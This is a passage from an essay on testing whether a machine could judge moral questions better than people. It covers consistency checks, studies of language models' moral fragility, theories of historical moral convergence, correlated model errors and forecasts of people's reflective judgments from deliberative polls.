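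Suppose 70 percent of people call a practice permissible, but people predict, on average, that 85 percent will. "Wrong" gets 30 percent of the votes, more than the predicted 15 percent, so the rule selects "wrong".

This might reflect insight. Suppose 95 percent of people would call the practice permissible if it were permissible, and 70 percent would call it permissible if it were wrong. Everyone starts out 70 percent confident that it is permissible and then thinks it over. By Bayes' rule, those who then say "permissible" should be 76 percent confident that it is, and those who say "wrong" should put the chance that it is permissible at 28 percent. The first group will predict that 89 percent of people say "permissible", and the second group will predict 77 percent.

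It might also reflect only insularity. Perhaps people who accept the practice rarely meet anyone who objects, while those who object are used to being outnumbered and guess the split about right.

| What produced the votes | Prediction of those who say "permissible" (%) | Prediction of those who say "wrong" (%) | Average prediction (%) | Actual share saying "permissible" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
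| The practice is wrong and some people have noticed | 89 | 77 | 85 | 70 |
| The majority overlooks dissent | 91 | 71 | 85 | 70 |

The rule uses only the last two columns, which are the same in both rows. Suppose 70 percent of a town accepts marriage between Black and white people, and the other 30 percent object but have learned to keep quiet. The townspeople predict 85 percent acceptance, so the rule's verdict is that such marriages are wrong. In a slaveholding town where 30 percent secretly oppose slavery, the same numbers give the verdict that slavery is wrong. Almost no panel in 1960 would have condemned hitting children. If 10 percent of people condemned it and everyone guessed 5 percent, the rule would have given the minority's answer, as it does for any minority opinion that people underestimate.

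### The assumption behind these methods

All these methods, when used to find correct answers, assume that people's answers are evidence of a fact. In Prelec and colleagues' model, each person receives a private piece of evidence, and the chance of receiving it depends on which answer is correct. Books list Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania because it is, and some people have read this. If Philadelphia were the capital, fewer people would deny that it is.

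Harman and Sturgeon disagreed about whether moral judgments are evidence of moral facts. If Harman was right, a passer-by's verdict that burning a cat is wrong is not evidence of a moral fact. The assumption that moral judgments are evidence is more plausible on Yudkowsky's view, because people who have thought longer about a question may have worked out more of what the shared standard implies.

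Prelec and colleagues write that their rule, unlike a prediction market, can handle unverifiable claims, such as conjectures about what would have happened under a different policy or law. People can apply it to such claims, but the evidence that it reduces errors comes from questions about capitals, biopsies and sale prices, whose answers the researchers could look up. Nobody can repeat that test on moral questions, so the 21.3 percent reduction in errors has not been shown for them.

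### Catching a judge in a contradiction

A more modest method is to look only for mistakes. If a moral question has one correct answer, a judge who changes her verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed must be wrong at least once. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such checks on systems that may be better than people. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give the team at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet say which.

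"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who should win. Yet Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero once Black had played it. An amateur can see that these evaluations conflict but would still lose to Leela. Occasional contradictions in a machine's moral judgments would therefore not rule out that it is better than people at ethics.

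The same checks found worse faults in language models of that time. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to his record. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built checks for forecasts whose outcomes will be known in 2028, when researchers can see whether the consistent forecasters were also the accurate ones. No such outcome will show whether a judgment about the permissibility of euthanasia was correct.

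Consistency checks on moral judgments have a further weakness. Under the rules of chess, rotating a pawnless board changes nothing, but people have to decide which changes to a moral case are irrelevant. Almost everyone agrees that the weather is irrelevant, but a utilitarian may say that it doesn't matter whether one kills a man by pushing him or by diverting a trolley, while a follower of Kant may think it matters a great deal. If a machine judges the two cases differently, the utilitarian will see a contradiction where the Kantian sees good judgment. The check is independent of moral theory only for changes that hardly anyone thinks relevant, such as rewording.

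### Rewording and irrelevant detail

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran such a test on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each dilemma and then altered versions of it.

| Change | Verdicts that changed (%) |
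|---|---|
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5 |
| A sentence added to influence the judge, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8 |
| The same events told from another point of view | 24.3 |

The models also gave a different verdict between 4 and 13 percent of the time when asked the same question again, so the small edits had little effect beyond chance. Changing the point of view clearly had an effect. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered dilemmas, and both found the central conflict intact in every one. Still, part of the change in verdicts may have been reasonable, because the way people tell a story about themselves can be evidence about them. The added sentences can be evidence too. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea that made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question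 with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him.

The format of the question mattered even more. The researchers tested 1,200 cases in three formats. One required an explanation before the verdict, one moved the instructions to a separate message, and one let the model reply freely. A model gave the same verdict in all three only 35.7 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the inconsistency, because another model had to sort the free replies into verdicts, and two people doing the same job agreed on only 66 percent of a sample. Even so, moving the instructions alone changed more than a fifth of verdicts on unaltered dilemmas.

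Newer models did better on a more lenient test. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases. They then added irrelevant details, short emotional stories or unrelated chat histories, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old ones. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, where 1 means identical. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A tiny model often scored close to that range, so the measure can detect failures.

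The additions often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this affected the format of the lists more than their content, but they cannot rule out that their measure is too coarse to detect real moral changes. For example, a list of ten features that loses only the decisive one would still look much like the original. The test also compares lists, not verdicts, so it does not show that newer models have stopped changing their verdicts when someone rewords a case.

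They also say that invariance "cannot establish correctness", and that a model producing generic lists would pass perfectly. Likewise, a judge who always blamed the narrator would never change a verdict in the Reddit test and would beat all four models. A judge who always sided with the richest person in the story would do nearly as well. Passing shows that a judge is coherent, at least in the respects tested.

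In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often assess models' moral justifications only with surface-level checks such as consistency. They propose that experts write out what each moral theory implies in particular cases. A tester could then score whether a model correctly derives a verdict from, say, utilitarian principles. This would provide an answer key for each theory, but it could not show which theory a better judge would use.

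Consistency checks can put an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. If a judge changes 24 percent of its verdicts between two versions of the same cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, at least one verdict in each changed pair is wrong. So at least 12 percent of all its verdicts are wrong, and its accuracy is at most 88 percent. Likewise, a panel of philosophers that changed half its verdicts when the cases were reordered could be right at most 75 percent of the time. A machine that changed only 4 percent could be right as much as 98 percent of the time, but a machine that was right only 10 percent of the time could get the same result.

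## Does convergence of moral views over time point to the truth?

Consistency checks and blind reviews draw on the opinions of one period, and everyone in a period can share a mistake. Over the past two centuries, however, many moral opinions have changed in the same direction in distant countries. If people who start with different moral views keep arriving at the same one, they may be discovering something true. A machine could then earn credit for holding such views before people do.

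### Williams's test

People come to agree for different reasons. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its expected path. The best explanation of their agreement is that the planet was there, and astronomers in Berlin soon found it. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, as its neighbours already did, but this agreement isn't evidence that the right is the correct side.

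The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), turned this difference into a test. Convergence supports a belief only if the best explanation for it is that the belief "represents how things are". Williams thought that scientists could reasonably hope for such convergence, but that people thinking about right and wrong in general terms could not. He allowed that humanity might one day agree about ethics, but argued that something other than moral reality would explain the agreement.

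He argues by comparison with colour. An account of how eyes work explains why people agree that grass is green, shows that eyes reliably tell surfaces apart, and explains why a colour-blind person makes mistakes. An account of how people came to agree that duelling is wrong would describe how they learned to live in a particular society. But people can live in many kinds of society, and the account would not show that theirs was the best.

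Williams still accepted that people have moral knowledge of a more local kind. Words such as "coward" and "brutality" describe and judge at once, and people who share such a word usually agree on when it applies. A machine might apply these words more accurately than most people do, and people experienced in using them could partly check its judgments. But they could not check in the same way whether people should judge each other by courage at all.

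Williams took an idealised physics as his model for the facts that could explain convergence. In Gifford Archives' *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam points out that economists explain prices by supply and demand, which physicists cannot define in their own terms. So the absence of wrongness from physics does not rule it out as an explanation of convergence in moral views. But wrongness still has to explain the history of moral opinion better than rival explanations do.

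### Huemer's argument from history

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) argues that moral views have converged toward liberalism over time, and that this is evidence that liberalism is true. Liberalism here means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Huemer points to the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. By modern standards there were no democracies in 1800, and now about half of all countries are democratic. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages, and Alexander was called "the Great" for conquests that would now be crimes. Some of these changes also have other causes, such as better policing, but attitudes have clearly changed.

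Huemer then tries to rule out explanations that don't involve moral truth. Genes change too slowly to explain why American racial segregation was respectable into the 1960s but defending it today would end a politician's career. Even if industrial economies had less use for slaves, that wouldn't explain why people also turned against torture, accepted votes for women and stopped admiring war. And if each change had a separate cause, it would be a coincidence that they all fit a single outlook.

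Huemer's own explanation begins with people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some, but seldom all, of their society's errors. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought oaths could not bind them. Once people had accepted Locke's position, the next generation could see that atheists deserved toleration too. Reformers also tend to be writers, teachers and politicians, so they have more influence than most people. Huemer argues that because moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, people were likely to see this eventually and abolish it. He does not claim that injustice physically pushes anyone.

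As with Sturgeon's test, the trouble is that people with opposite moral views can all use the argument. A defender of slavery could say that moral beliefs tend to become less accurate over time, and he would predict the same history. Huemer can reply that he has described a mechanism and the defender has not. He can add that evolution and competition between societies would lead people to favour their own group, whereas believing in everyone's equality goes against both. That is a good reason to distrust the older views, but a weaker reason to trust the newer ones, because something other than insight might have spread them.

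### Power, trade, imitation and media

The worldwide rejection of slavery would be stronger evidence of moral truth if every country had reached it independently. But some moral changes spread through outside pressure. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, its navy seized slave ships and its diplomats pressed other governments to sign treaties against the trade. Brazil effectively closed its slave trade in 1850, after British warships had entered its ports. Japanese women won the vote in 1945, under American occupation. European governments that wanted to join the Council of Europe in the 1990s had to agree to give up the death penalty. Huemer could fairly reply that power explains how these views spread, but not why the powerful countries adopted them. Even so, there are far fewer separate discoveries to explain.

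Trade could change moral views because merchants profit from dealing honestly with strangers, and because wealthier people can afford to be generous. Huemer objects that the aristocrats of earlier centuries were rich and secure and still oppressed everyone else. Mass media also change people's views. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found that after cable television reached villages in India, women there became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife. Their new opinion could still be true, since they may have learned from television that marriages could be different. But television can spread a bad opinion in the same way, so the change alone is not evidence for or against the new opinion.

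*Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster, 2019) argues that anti-realists have more ways to explain this history than Huemer allows, and that they explain it better than he does. Huemer's best point against them is that the changes in moral views fit together, which a list of separate causes does not explain. An anti-realist therefore needs one cause that works across many issues.

### Which arguments win

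Pontus Strimling and his colleagues in Sweden have proposed such a cause, which they call moral argument theory. In their account, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity do so mainly with conservatives. The theory predicts that an opinion will spread if it has an *argument advantage*, meaning that people can defend it better than the opposing opinion with the first kind of argument.

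*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer model to show how liberals and conservatives can drift toward the same view. Suppose that half of the population accepts gay marriage, that 1,000 liberals are also evenly split, and that each of them hears one argument from a randomly chosen person. Then 250 of the liberals who reject gay marriage hear an argument for it, and 250 of those who accept it hear an argument against it. Say that 10% of the first 250 change sides but only 6% of the second, because arguments from purity and authority don't move liberals much. Then 25 people switch to acceptance and 15 switch away from it, a net gain of 10. Among 1,000 conservatives, 25 switch each way. But slightly more people now argue for gay marriage, so conservatives hear that side more often and begin to drift toward acceptance too.

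The team first tested the theory in 2019 against 44 years of American polls. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the study covered 74 issues. Opinions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness were more likely to gain ground, and they gained it faster. Support for gay rights rose quickly because the arguments against them rest mostly on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved slowly because both sides can appeal to harm or fairness. In the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues again found, across 33 issues in 94 societies, that these arguments predicted the direction of change. An experiment described in Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* supports one of the theory's assumptions. It found that arguments about care and fairness can move both sides, while conservative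 arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative.

This is a serious rival to Huemer's account, because it explains with one mechanism why many opinions move in a liberal direction and keep doing so. The model doesn't depend on which opinions are true, so a wrong opinion would spread just as well if it were easier to defend by appeal to harm and fairness. A realist can answer that people who respond to harm and fairness are recognizing moral reasons, so the theory describes how people learn. Someone who takes purity or loyalty more seriously will say that it describes how people lose sight of moral reasons they used to recognize. Choosing between these readings requires deciding which considerations matter morally, and the polling data can't settle that.

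### How much convergence there is

Huemer writes that societies across the world are converging on liberal values, but *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) found that the spread of national averages grew over time on 27 of 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in dozens of countries since 1981. The median correlation between time and spread was 0.28, a modest trend toward disagreement. Countries diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, chiefly between the rich West and the rest, while neighbouring countries grew more alike.

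Both this finding and Strimling's can be true, even though they draw on much of the same survey data. Suppose acceptance of homosexuality rises from 40 to 80 percent in one country and from 20 to 30 percent in another. Both countries become more accepting, but the gap grows from 20 points to 50. Strimling and colleagues predicted something like this, since in their model opinions change faster where more people are liberal. The slower country might catch up in the long run. Huemer expects convergence to take centuries, so forty years of growing differences do not refute him, but they mean that the convergence he wants to explain is partly a prediction.

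Philosophers spend more time than most people on moral arguments, so one might expect their views to converge first. Derek Parfit hoped they would, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he examined three theories. Under the first, people should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Under the second, inspired by Kant, they should follow the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Under the third, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that the three theories, properly stated, support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

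If three groups had reached the same theory separately, their agreement would be like that of Le Verrier and Adams. But Parfit brought the theories together himself, and he revised them along the way. Scanlon replied with "How I Am Not a Kantian", and Susan Wolf suggested in "Hiking the Range" that the theories did not all lead to the same place. Parfit also claimed that people would largely agree if they knew the facts, thought carefully and were free of distorting influences, but nobody has observed people under those conditions. He thought that deep disagreement under them would count against his belief in moral truths.

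In the PhilPapers surveys, 56 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism in 2009, and about 62 percent did in 2020. They agreed less over time about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, with support falling from 68 to 63 percent and opposition rising from 8 to 13 percent. These shifts are small and may partly reflect a change in the sample, because the 2009 figures cover staff at 99 leading departments and the 2020 figures cover a much broader group. In 2009, about 26 percent favoured deontology, 24 percent consequentialism and 18 percent virtue ethics. The 2020 figures are all higher, partly because respondents could then choose more than one answer, so they do not show a trend toward any of the three.

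In a 2015 paper on why there isn't more progress in philosophy, David Chalmers, who ran the surveys with David Bourget, concluded that philosophers have not converged on the big questions the way scientists and mathematicians have on theirs. In the 2009 survey of 30 questions, the only answer with more than 80 percent support was that there is an external world. A good argument in philosophy tends to make disagreement more sophisticated, because opponents can usually reject one of its premises. Philosophers agree on many everyday moral questions, but on the questions where a machine might surpass people, there has so far been little convergence among experts for it to anticipate.

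### Forecasting a shift in advance

Anyone who looks back over history can choose which examples to cite. Suppose there are 20 unpopular moral views, and each has a 40 percent chance of gaining ground over the next thirty years whether or not it is correct. About eight will gain ground, and a historian could later present those eight as a record of moral discovery. If exactly eight did, naming them all in advance would be much more impressive, because the chance of picking those eight at random is about one in 126,000.

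Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested their theory this way. They first checked how well it would have predicted American opinion on 63 issues in 2018 from earlier polls. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that assumes opinion stays the same and one that extends past trends. The table gives each method's typical error, calculated as the square root of its average squared error.

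| Forecast made | From arguments (points) | From past trends (points) | Assuming no change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years ahead | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 6 years ahead | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 4 years ahead | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 years ahead | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Forecasts based on the arguments were more accurate than those based on past trends when looking four or more years ahead, but not two. However, the team had collected people's ratings of the arguments long after 2010, and an argument may look stronger once its side has won. So they also published forecasts for 102 opinions before the results of the 2020 survey came out. Ethical Psychology, a blog that quotes the paper's discussion, reports that these forecasts got the direction of change right in two-thirds of cases, and in three-quarters once the researchers excluded issues affected by singular events. Guessing would get about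 half right, so this is a modest success.

A forecast made in advance is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it is evidence of how well the forecaster understands people. Strimling's team predicted opinions without claiming to know which were true. A machine that forecast moral opinion would first have to do better than their simple method. If it did, it might understand the moral questions better, or it might only understand better how people argue, how generations replace each other and what governments will do.

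The signal is also very slow. Between 2010 and 2018, the typical American opinion in the team's data moved by about 6.7 percentage points, or 0.8 points a year, and part of that was measurement error. At that rate, an opinion takes nearly fifty years to rise from 30 to 70 percent. If a machine condemned a common practice today, people might not know until the 2070s whether public opinion had followed, and by then nobody would be using that machine. In the meantime, a machine that advised millions of people could help cause the shift it had forecast.

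Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on text written before 1900 and testing whether it condemned things that people accepted then and reject now. They would have to keep later writing out of the training data, and hindsight would also influence their choice of questions. A good result would suggest that a machine can develop moral views ahead of those in its training text. The researchers would still be assuming that today's views are better than those of 1900, which is reasonable for slavery and votes for women but less certain for many questions that people still dispute.

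### When AI models agree with one another

AI models could converge much faster than societies do. But if ten models from different companies all judge a practice wrong, their agreement counts as fewer than ten independent opinions to the extent that they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose *n* judges each give a score with some error, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging independent judges divides the variance of the error by *n*. When errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by

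$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

which is the effective number of independent judges. For ten models with a correlation of 0.8, it is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

| Number of models | Effective number if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, any number of models counts as at most 1.25 independent judges. Suppose each model is right 80 percent of the time and both verdicts are equally likely at the start. If ten independent models agreed, the odds that they were right would be about a million to one. With a correlation of 0.8, the ten would count as about 1.2 judges, and the odds would be only about 5 to 1. This figure is rough because the formula is for averages, not votes. By the same formula, the 94 societies in Strimling's study would count as about three if their correlation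 were 0.3.

Models' moral verdicts are alike. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, pairs of the three leading models gave the same verdict on 91.2 percent of items on average, slightly more often than pairs of people did. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, gave five classic dilemmas to models from eight companies, including DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. In one, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs but he cannot afford. In another, nine people are in a lifeboat that can save eight. The models made broadly similar judgments and usually stressed preventing harm, being fair and attending to context. They differed in how willing they were to choose at all and in how much weight they gave to rules rather than results.

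The formula uses the correlation between models' errors, but models may also agree because they are right. Researchers can tell these cases apart on questions with known answers. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues studied several hundred language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a question with four options would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. Nobody can calculate the correlation between errors on moral questions, so the 0.8 above is only an illustration. But there is no obvious reason to expect models to be more independent about ethics than about facts.

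Neuman and colleagues expect substantial overlap in the text the eight models learned from, and they think some of the models' shared caution comes from later training, in which companies reward certain kinds of answer. They can't separate the two effects because the companies don't publish enough about either. If most of the text the models share treats a practice as acceptable, they will probably all treat it as acceptable whether or not it is, so their agreement is weak evidence. Some people therefore propose building AIs in deliberately different ways and seeing whether they still agree.

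Agreement would be more interesting if the models all rejected something that most of their training text defended. Their shared training text could not explain that so easily, much as imitation of human players could not explain AlphaGo's move 37. The companies' later training might still explain it, and so might moral argument theory. Arguments about harm and fairness have tended to win over the public in recent decades. Models that stress them would probably disagree with today's majority in the direction opinion is already moving, and many of their unpopular verdicts would later become popular, even if the models had no more insight into ethics than the people whose arguments they had learned.

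## Can a machine be tested by predicting what people would judge on reflection?

A tester could ask a machine to forecast how a person's view on a moral question will change after she learns the relevant facts and hears good arguments on both sides, and then check whether the forecast was right. One person can change her mind this way in a weekend, while public opinion can take decades to move, which is too slow for a test.

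This test fits the fixed-computation view. If people's own values set the moral standard, and people know only some of its results, their judgments after reflection should usually be closer to the standard than their first judgments. If a machine had predicted at the time that the man in Yudkowsky's whipping example would change his mind, it would have judged better than he did, by a standard he soon accepted.

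Unlike a test of agreement with an expert panel, this test allows a machine to disagree with everyone today and still outperform them. A machine could plausibly predict reflective judgments better than any individual, since most people have thought hard about only a few moral questions, while a machine could learn from records of thousands of people changing their minds.

### Running the test

Suppose a tester picks 200 people at random to consider whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments.

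1. She asks each person for a first judgment, and 60 percent approve.
2. The machine forecasts the share that will approve at the end, and she seals the forecast. Some members of the panel and some professional pollsters make forecasts too.
3. The panel spends a weekend with checked facts, the best arguments on both sides and time to talk. The machine supplies none of this, because a machine that steers the judgments can make its own forecast come true.
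4. She asks everyone again, and 45 percent approve.
5. She scores each forecast by its squared error.

If *f* is the forecast share and *r* is the final share, both written as fractions, the score is

$$\text{error} = (f-r)^2$$

A machine that forecast 47 percent has a squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004. Someone who expected no change has a squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225, which is about 56 times as large. The no-change forecast is the baseline because anyone who has seen the first survey can make it.

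Squaring the error rewards a forecaster for stating what it really expects. If the machine assigns equal probability to final shares of 40 and 50 percent, a forecast of 45 percent has a squared error of 0.0025 either way. A forecast of 40 percent has a squared error of either 0 or 0.01, which averages 0.005.

A forecaster who knew exactly how the whole country would answer after such a weekend would still have an average error of about 0.0012, because a random sample of 200 people rarely matches the country exactly. The machine's error of 0.0004 was therefore partly luck, and a fair comparison needs dozens of questions rather than one.

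People also change their answers for no particular reason. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study that asked people, ten times in two weeks, the same questions about which patient should get the only available kidney. If people's answers vary, a single survey may not capture what they really think. The tester can allow for this with a second group that answers twice and receives no information in between. If approval in that group drifts from 60 to 57 percent, the weekend accounts for about 12 of the panel's 15-point change.

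The overall approval rate can also hide most of the changes of mind. In a panel of 100 people, 25 of the 60 who approved of the experiments might turn against them, and 10 of the 40 who objected might switch to approving. Approval would fall by only 15 points, even though 35 people had changed sides. In a harder version of the test, the machine gives the probability that each person will approve at the end. The tester squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for objection, and averages the results, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain that nobody would switch would score 0.35, and one who knew only how often each side switches would score 0.22. To score below 0.22, the machine would have to tell which people were going to change their minds.

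### The first attempt

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt at something like this, though it did not involve ethics. The team, from Oxford and a research organisation called Ought, tried to predict what people conclude after careful thought, partly from what they say at first. A careful judgment may take hours to collect and a quick one takes seconds, so the team hoped that a machine could learn from many quick answers and a few slow ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that training fast systems to imitate careful human judgment might also help keep AI aligned with human aims.

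The researchers set two tasks. In one, people estimated, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, for instance whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Each person answered with a probability and could then revise it twice. For the estimates, they had 15 seconds for the first answer, another 60 for the second and another 180 for the third. For the political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

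More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments. The researchers hid some of the slow answers, had several algorithms predict them, and scored the predictions by squared error. They also tried two forecasters that knew the true answers.

| Forecaster | Error on estimates | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Knows the truth, and assumes everyone is certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
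| Knows the truth, and how confident people usually are | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm was better than guessing, but not by much, especially on politics. It used only the answers other people had given to the same question, not the question's text or any information about who was answering. Such a method has no data for a new question, which is where a superhuman moral judge would be most useful.

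Evans and colleagues said their data had serious limitations and was unlikely to be good for testing algorithms. The extra minutes changed people's answers less than the team had hoped. Half the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer, so the team could not separate differences between people from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may all have been equally skilled. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also had too few examples to learn what makes a question hard. The team recommended tasks that require people to do more research, where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. They also wanted many more answers from each person and many more questions, answered mostly with quick judgments.

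Both tasks had known answers, but the method doesn't require them. The team began a third task without them, in which researchers rated how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but abandoned it because volunteers supplied too few ratings. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with moral questions. Most later studies have tested only half of it, predicting either what people think now or how their views will change.

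### Predicting what people think now

Language models have become very good at predicting people's judgments, at least about everyday American norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings by 555 Americans of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating of each scenario. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and every participant's ratings were further off than that. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each came closer than at least 96 percent of the participants.

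The comparison favours the models because the people gave their own opinions, while the models estimated an average. Suppose five people rate a scenario 3 and five rate it 7. A model that estimates the average, 5, has no error, while each person has an error of 2 without having made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared norm. That is reasonable for belching in a lift but much less so for abortion, where people know that others disagree and mean to give their own view.

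In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the same team then removed the difference by asking 320 people to estimate the norms and comparing the results with six models. The models still clearly beat the average person, who often gave extreme answers even when asked for an average. Pooling people's estimates improved them greatly because their mistakes were unrelated, but pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models made similar mistakes. Combining people's and models' estimates worked best.

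A tester should therefore compare a machine with the panel's pooled forecast as well as with each member's. If ten people each miss by about 10 points in unrelated directions, the average of their forecasts will miss by about 3. A machine that misses by 5 would be more accurate than a typical member but less accurate than the pooled forecast.

The models share some mistakes. For example, people gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. The researchers suspect that it interpreted this as reading a novel during the service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models also predicted more punishment of people who break norms, and more intervention, than people favoured.

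### Predicting changes of mind

Experiments in which people read something and then answer questions come closer to the second half of the test. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts and compare their answers to measure each text's effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as people's forecasts did. The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports that GPT-4's training data ended before many of the studies came out, so the model can't have made all its predictions by remembering results.

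This is good evidence that a machine can forecast how new information moves opinion. But a high correlation is easier to achieve than a low squared error, because a forecaster who predicts every effect at twice its real size has a perfect correlation. People also typically spend only a few minutes on a survey experiment, so their answers hardly count as judgments on reflection.

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what a "representative microcosm of the public" would think with time and resources to consider an issue (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, have them discuss the issue, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* reports that average opinions often move substantially, that participants learn facts, and that the two sides can end up closer together on complex policy questions.

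These polls already produce the records needed for the prediction test. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses three of them, including two forums run with Meta, in which participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10 before seeing any briefing and again after the last session. One of the three, *Shaping Our Future*, had no control group, so it is hard to tell whether its participants' answers changed because of reflection or drift.

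*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 artificial participants, giving each the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real person who had answered the first survey. Six models were used in turn to play these participants, who read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table shows the share who chose "resume" among those who chose a side.

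| Stage | Real panel (%) | Range across the six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After the study materials | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The artificial panel ended up against the reactors in every model's simulation, although the real panel favoured them. On the scoring rule above, the simulations' errors ranged from 0.010 to 0.082, while a forecast of no change from the first survey would have had an error of 0.0005. The debates also made little difference to the artificial participants, who finished within 9 points of the same result when they wrote monologues without seeing one another's arguments.

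This result is strong evidence against using simulated crowds as forecasters, but weaker evidence against machines as forecasters in general. A model can forecast directly, as the models in the norm studies did, without simulating 498 people. The Korean poll was also a poor test of predicting change, since there was hardly any net change and a forecast of "no change" was bound to do well. Asking the models to forecast this poll directly would not test them, because all six knew the outcome when Jang and colleagues asked them outright. Testers would have to use polls that have not yet taken place.

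### A good sociologist

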